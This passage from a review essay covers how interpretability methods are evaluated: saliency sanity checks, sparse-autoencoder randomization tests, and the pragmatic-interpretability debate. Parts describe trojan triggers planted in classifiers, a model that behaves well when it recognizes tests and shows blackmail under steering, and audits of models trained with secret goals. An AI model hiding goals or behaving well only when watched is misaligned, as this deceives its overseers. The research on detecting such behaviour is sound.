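The team then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers and rate each model from 1 (definitely do not sell) to 5 (definitely sell). With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both. Participants firmly rejected the models with other faults, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They might have relied more on the maps in a task where they could not judge the answers themselves.

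In the bird and dog experiment, the researchers knew to look at the background. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied cases where nobody knows where the fault is, as with the pneumonia team. They added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, so that a network learned to estimate age from the tag. On tagged images, they compared the saliency maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, and Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the weight test, scored highest. But maps for a network that did not use the tag still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an auditor who wrongly suspected the tag would have seen some support for the suspicion.

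In the accompanying study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on a similar five-point scale. Some knew what kind of false cue to look for and some did not. These were the median ratings for a model that relied on a false cue:

| Explanation shown | Not told about the cue | Told about the cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (an averaged gradient map) | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
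| TCAV (tests for a concept the user names) | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but only those given both TCAV and a warning rejected the model. Caution alone is not much help, since people who saw the influential training images also rated a sound model 3. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure to compare explanations and gives a more optimistic assessment of whether some of them can reveal unknown cues. But the 2022 user study is better evidence about debugging than the randomization tests, because it measured what people did with the explanations.

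### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images decided some of the 2018 results. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit, as a trained network should. Their saliency maps can then look alike even if the method describes both networks correctly. Many ImageNet photographs have a similar problem because they show one centred object that matches the label.

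They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something. In one, each image showed two ImageNet objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the object from one group of categories. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both objects for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. It also passed a test on MNIST images with added shapes, where one network had learned to name the digit and another the shape.

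This shows that Guided Backpropagation's maps can depend on what a network has learned. But the evidence consists of example pictures, which the 2018 paper had warned against relying on, with no measure of how often the method succeeds. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that nobody should debug a model with a method that does not depend on it. They doubt that this principle rules out many methods, since both of the ones they tried pass when given suitable tasks.

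*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two kinds of test. An occlusion test covers the regions that a map marks as most important with blurred patches and measures how far the network's score falls. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better on this test than the gradient or Integrated Gradients, but it did worse than both on the weight-randomization test.

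One cause they found is the measure of similarity. SSIM, a standard score for how alike two images look, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of two maps A and B, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A noisy method therefore scores well whether or not its maps describe the network. Gradient maps of deep networks are known to be noisy, so part of their success may come from this.

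The other cause is the order of randomization. Randomizing from the top down leaves the lower layers intact until late in the test, and strong signals from those layers tend to stay important even under random weights. Suppose two equally large groups of signals feed into a unit, and every signal in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other. When the strong group's total is positive, Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that the weak group's total exceeds the strong group's at most about 3% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, randomizing one layer changed the outputs only partly, so an accurate explanation should also have changed only partly.

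These arguments do not explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps had still barely changed at the last step of the 2018 test, when the lower layers were random too. The 2020 study found the same insensitivity to the upper layers in another network. A method like this may do well on occlusion tests because it highlights the main object, which the network's output usually depends on, even though it does not show how the upper layers use that object.

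Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanation. They would use the test only to check whether randomization changes the explanation at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Neither objection rules out this limited use, provided the experimenter chooses images on which a trained and an untrained network should differ.

### Random language models

Mechanistic interpretability researchers, who try to work out the internal computations of neural networks, encountered a similar problem with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A single number in a language model's activations often responds to several unrelated things. One hypothesis is that the model stores more concepts than its activations have numbers by giving each concept its own direction in activation space.

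An SAE is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder rebuilds x as a sum of directions d_j, one for each active entry:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b.

Here b is a fixed offset. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where x̂ is the reconstruction of x and the second term penalizes activity in z. Some designs instead allow only a fixed number of active entries in z. For example, an SAE for a layer with 2,304 activations may have 73,728 entries, called latents, of which about 160 are active at once.

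Nobody can label so many latents by hand, so researchers have another language model read passages that activate a latent and write a description, such as "legal terms". A model then uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's automatic interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the 2018 weight test on these scores, citing it as the basis for their own. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. The trained and random models had similar scores in many settings, though the gap was wider for the smallest models and narrow for the largest. As a control, they fed a model fresh random noise in place of each word,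 and the score fell almost to chance, so the measure does detect some kinds of nonsense.

The likely explanation is similar to the one for edges. Words are already distinct and mostly rare, and a random network may preserve that structure just as a random filter preserves outlines. Latents from random models tended to respond to a single word or word fragment, which is easy to describe. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues measured this difference by how widely each latent's activity spreads over the vocabulary. So the SAEs had found something in the trained models that was missing from the random ones, but the usual score did not reflect it.

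### Random parts in the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Unlike in the 2018 weight test, the activations still come from a trained model. The test checks whether an SAE needs learned directions to score well.

They made three versions with restricted training. The first had a decoder fixed at random directions, and the second had a fixed random encoder. In the third, the decoder's directions started at random and could move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. They trained everything else as usual.

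The handicapped SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on the main measures. For interpretability, they scored 0.87 against 0.90. On sparse probing, which tests whether a single latent can identify a concept such as the sentiment of a review, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. On causal editing, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. An editing test might swap latents between "Paris" and "Tokyo" so that the model's answers place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak.

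No single handicapped version achieved all of this, as results for one SAE design on the Gemma-2-2B language model show:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Nearly random decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fully random versions were clearly worse at rebuilding the activations and at editing. The nearly random decoder also leaves room for learning, since a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component 0.6 times its length. Korznikov and colleagues reply that a random starting point is still almost never close enough to any particular concept's direction to reach it. Across the models and layers they tested, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons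 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The scores therefore reflect learning to some extent, but much less than researchers had assumed.

A separate experiment supports the criticism more directly. The team generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mostly those active most often, while the fourth recovered 43%. Real activations may have a different structure, but the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct its data fairly well without finding the directions that generated it.

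*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making comparison with randomized models a routine statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to B randomized models and counts the number, k, whose explanations score at least as well as the real model's. The p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). With 99 random models and 30 that match or beat the real one, p is 0.31, and the score gives little reason to think the method has found anything the model learned. If none match it, p is 0.01. Even then, the researcher has shown only that the explanation scores better than chance would predict, and needs a separate experiment to learn whether it helps anyone.

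## What the later engineering critique took over and what it changed

From 2023 on, several researchers who study the insides of neural networks argued that their field should judge its methods mainly by whether they help people do useful things with models, compared with the alternatives. This argument, the engineering critique, repeats much from the explainable-AI papers, but for a different purpose.

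### Casper's standard

Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, published a series of posts in 2023 called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. He judges an interpretation by how useful it is. Suppose a researcher generates a picture of what activates one unit in an image classifier, and the picture looks like dogs. For Casper, "this unit detects dogs" is only a hypothesis. If the unit also responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs, the evidence is still weak, because the unit may do something more complicated that happens to correlate with dogs. Casper would accept the hypothesis if removing the unit stopped the network from recognizing dogs, including unusual ones, but left its other classifications unchanged. He also accepts interpretations that let researchers correctly predict how a network will handle unfamiliar inputs, or replace the network with a simpler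 system that does the same job.

To assess published papers, Casper searched the 2021 programme of NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, for titles containing "interpretability". He found four papers, and none connected its method to a practical use. One called its saliency maps "obviously" better than others based on example pictures. Another introduced a logic for describing models and measured only how fast the software ran. Searching by title kept Casper from hand-picking weak papers, but four is a tiny sample, and the paper on logic had only theoretical aims.

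Casper and colleagues also built a benchmark for finding faults by planting 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden flaw that makes the network give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears in the image. An ordinary test set can miss it because the test images need not contain the trigger. They used nine methods to generate images showing what the network responds to, then asked people to identify each trigger from those images in a multiple-choice test. Several methods hardly helped. Even with the better ones, people chose the right trigger less than half the time on average. They did best when they saw the output of all nine methods together.

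In a related test, the team ran 16 saliency methods on images that contained a trigger and measured the average per-pixel difference between each map and an ideal map with 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually scored better than an edge detector, but all except one almost always scored worse than a blank image.

Casper warns that a map can score worse than the blank image and still be informative. Suppose an image has 100 pixels and the trigger covers four. The blank image is wrong only on those four, so its average error is 0.04. A map that marks all four correctly but puts a faint 0.1 on every other pixel has an average error of 0.096, although anyone looking at it would see the trigger. Casper also points out that the blank image is easy to beat, since a map that marks one trigger pixel and nothing else would do better (with an error of 0.03 in this example). The trojan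 benchmark is better evidence about usefulness because people used the methods in it.

In *EIS II*, the second post of the series, Casper tells a parable based on a 2015 incident in which users found that Google's image software often labelled Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice works out which neurons and weights are responsible and supports her account with five kinds of evidence. When another researcher edits the model based on her account, it starts labelling gorillas as humans. Bob knows nothing about neural networks, but he notices that the training data contain few Black people. He has the model retrained on better data, which mostly fixes the problem. The parable illustrates why Casper thinks Alice's method should have to compete with Bob's, though it isn't evidence of how often Bob's approach wins.

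### DeepMind's proxy tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had given up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main aim. The team now starts from what it calls a North Star, a goal that matters for the safety of future AI systems. Since nobody can experiment on future systems, it then chooses a measurable task on today's models, called a proxy task, to stand in for the goal. It tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only if those fail.

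Part of the reason was that the team regretted its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It had judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations at a given level of sparsity. New designs improved this score, but the team could not say what a smaller error would let anyone do. It learned more by testing SAEs on tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE latents would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, but the tests showed that this was mostly false.

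SAEs were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model knows any facts about a particular person. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) says that SAEs do worse than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. These tools include linear probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, and steering vectors, which are directions added to or subtracted from the activations to change how the model behaves.

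The team's main example of useful work comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it for misaligned behaviour, such as blackmail, and measured a rate of 0%. But the model had become much better at recognizing tests, and behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore compared the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a conversation with a real user:

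v = a(test) − a(real user).

They subtracted a multiple of v from the activations while the model worked, and the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%.

The 8% may not be a good estimate of how the model would behave outside a test. If v also contained concepts related to misalignment, subtracting it might have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but says it is important to check. Lindsey's team also found several vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so the result depends on the choice of vector. The experiment is stronger evidence that the original 0% was misleading than that the true rate is 8%.

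### Actionability

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, treat usefulness as a matter of degree. They call interpretability research actionable if it leads to decisions, outside interpretability research, that people would not otherwise have made. *Concreteness* is how precisely the research specifies the action. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low on concreteness, and exact instructions score high. *Validation* is how well experiments support the claim that the action works.

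Research that scores low on both criteria can still matter later. One study described certain layers of language models as a memory that matches keys to values. It recommended no action, but other researchers used the idea to build methods for editing the facts a model has stored, and those methods score high on both. Orgad and colleagues also give a high score to the study in which grandmasters learned chess concepts from AlphaZero.

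The later critics object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other. If researchers use an SAE to make a model refuse harmful requests, they should show that it works better than a well-written prompt or a little fine-tuning (further training). This is a demanding test, since prompting and fine-tuning often outperformed interpretability methods at steering language models in the AxBench benchmark. Researchers also don't find it easy to make their work actionable, even when they aim to. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submissions were marked as not actionable enough by at least one reviewer.

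### Which ideas have a documented source

Casper builds on the explainable-AI papers. He lists Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim, Rudin, and Krishnan as critical reading, and shows a figure from the 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues when he discusses saliency maps. *EIS II* quotes Krishnan's argument that interpretability is often a means to another end.

Orgad and colleagues cite Lipton's point that "interpretability" has too many meanings. They agree with Doshi-Velez and Kim that a field without clear criteria may prefer appealing methods to useful ones, but say that evaluation should focus on the specific decisions and interventions an insight makes possible. The difference is small in cases like the loan experiment, which already measures the officers' decisions. It is larger when a researcher uses an insight to edit a model, because the three levels of evaluation concern explanations that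 people read.

It is harder to establish what the DeepMind team took from the earlier work. In its acknowledgements, the team thanks Casper, Been Kim and Christopher Potts, among others, for making some of these points earlier and influencing the team. Kim co-wrote the 2017 and 2018 papers and, as Nanda mentions in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, runs another interpretability team at DeepMind. But the acknowledgements do not connect Kim to any particular idea. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists Kim under the pragmatic approach, but it also lists the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, so the list is weak evidence of who shaped the approach.

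The older ideas could also have reached safety researchers indirectly, for example through *Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the forum LessWrong that relied heavily on Lipton's paper. But Casper complains in *EIS V* that safety researchers pay too little attention to academic work outside their community, so they could plausibly have rediscovered the ideas independently.

| Earlier claim | Later version | Link |
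|---|---|---|
| Interpretability is often a means to an end (Krishnan) | An interpretation is good if it is useful (Casper) | Cited |
| Researchers should evaluate explanations rigorously (Doshi-Velez and Kim) | The field needs benchmarks based on useful tasks (Casper) | Cited |
| Some saliency maps resemble edge maps (Adebayo and colleagues) | Saliency methods should beat an edge detector and a blank image (Casper) | Cited |
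| Evaluation should match the claim (Doshi-Velez and Kim) | Evaluation should measure the decisions an insight enables (Orgad and colleagues) | Cited, with a stated difference |
| A post-hoc method needs a clear objective and evidence (Lipton) | Research should name an action and validate it (Orgad and colleagues) | Similar; they cite the paper for another point |
| Formal measures need validation with people (Doshi-Velez and Kim) | Better reconstruction does not show that SAEs are useful (Google DeepMind) | Similar; Kim thanked in general terms |

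### What changed

The loan experiment compared the tool with a colleague's notes. The later critics would ask whether the bank could have reduced errors just as much by retraining the model on better records. A tool could match the colleague's notes and still fail this test if retraining is cheaper and works better.

The later critique also gave human readers a smaller role. Casper wants people to check interpretations rather than produce them, and suggests that some tools may not need people at all. A steering vector can change a model's behaviour without providing an explanation. Orgad and colleagues keep more of the older approach. They still ask for experiments with users when a method is meant to help those users, such as doctors, because explanations do not reliably improve people's performance.

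These changes follow from a different aim. Lipton, and Doshi-Velez and Kim, were writing about doctors, courts and lenders, who have to justify decisions about particular people. Casper said in a podcast interview (Filan, 2023) that using interpretability to establish legal accountability would be fine but was unlikely to prevent a catastrophe. He was more interested in finding and fixing flaws, especially dangerous behaviour that appears only on very unusual inputs. For that purpose, it matters little whether a loan applicant could follow the explanation.

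The word "proxy" also changed its meaning. For Doshi-Velez and Kim, a proxy is a formal measure of an explanation's quality, such as the number of factors it lists. The reconstruction error of an SAE is a proxy in this sense, and Google DeepMind regrets relying on this kind of measure. The proxy tasks it now recommends are closer to an application-grounded evaluation, because someone has to accomplish something with the method. But the application in these tasks is a substitute for one that does not exist yet.

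### The case for curiosity and theory

Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered the DeepMind team with the history of the telescope. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making spectacles, a practical product that greatly lengthened people's working lives. In 1609, Galileo made a telescope with Murano lenses and showed it to the Venetian senators, who saw its military value and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, which had no military use, and found moons orbiting Jupiter. Bau thinks neural networks offer a similar opportunity because they are the first intelligence other than the human mind that scientists can take apart completely.

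The story shows that research without a practical goal can pay off enormously, but not how often it does, because people don't tell stories about research that found nothing. A reader also objected that Galileo was already working on the great scientific questions of his time, rather than being idly curious. Bau agreed and expanded the essay's discussion of the debate over whether the Earth moves around the Sun.

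Potts (2025) argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that a field that tries to do without theory is like epidemiology without genetics. He cites discoveries that led to better models, including induction heads, parts of language models that help them continue patterns from earlier in a text. Researchers used that finding to improve a different type of network. Potts concedes that interpretability has so far done little for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour and, as far as the public knows, the company fixed it without analysing the model's internal mechanisms. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on behavioural tests in the near term and invest in interpretability for the long term.

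The critics would keep some basic research. Casper gave Filan three reasons for shifting the balance away from it: powerful systems might arrive soon, most interpretability work in AI safety was already basic research, and practical tests show sooner whether the field is making progress. The Google DeepMind team also thinks some researchers should follow their curiosity, but suggests they set a time limit in advance and then look for a task that confirms their findings. The team aims for two weeks but says the best length varies.

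A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to succeed within ten years. The DeepMind team admits that it may be giving up some breakthroughs. The team's own main example partly supports the objection, because Lindsey's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result at the end, but not for guiding the research. The DeepMind team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so it is more likely than most to stumble on something important.

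### Whether proxy tasks lose sight of the goal

A team working on a proxy task may get better at the task without getting closer to the goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and miss a model that deceives people more carefully. Google DeepMind advises researchers to keep looking for ways that progress on the task might not bring them closer to the goal. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the pragmatic approach but considers this advice insufficient, because it gives researchers no method for detecting the problem before they have spent months on the wrong task. The objection is sound, and it applies to any evaluation that substitutes a measurable goal for one that nobody can measure.

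In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, the blogger Yogesh worries that a focus on tasks will crowd out understanding. Researchers who look inside a model have to compete with people who skip that extra work and only try to improve the result. The projects that win this competition will survive, whether or not they taught anyone how the model works. Yogesh's example is a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers acknowledge that the descriptions may include things the activations do not contain. Such a tool might do well on a task for a while and still give a false account of the model.

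But a task can also test understanding directly. One research project supervised by the DeepMind team studied what language models learn when developers train them to reason step by step. The researchers suspected that the original model could already go back and correct its mistakes, but was bad at judging when to do so. They let the original model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage, as they had predicted. For projects like this, Google DeepMind asks for a prediction that could have failed, and puts less weight on beating other methods. This answers much of Yogesh's objection. However, the team still expects the findings to matter for safety, so research with no such connection would remain at a disadvantage.

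Hidden-goal audits test understanding by asking people to discover what a model is trying to do. In an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, one group of researchers trained a model to pursue a secret goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to find it. As in the trojan benchmark, the auditors' answers can be right or wrong, but the auditors have no list of triggers to start from. In the interview that mentions Kim, Nanda says that one auditor in New York finished before teammates on the Pacific coast had started work. The DeepMind team considers it a weakness that the auditors had access to a dataset containing a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents, which had been used to instil the goal. Some of the successful methods therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search. If a model had acquired a hidden goal by accident, there might be no such documents to search.
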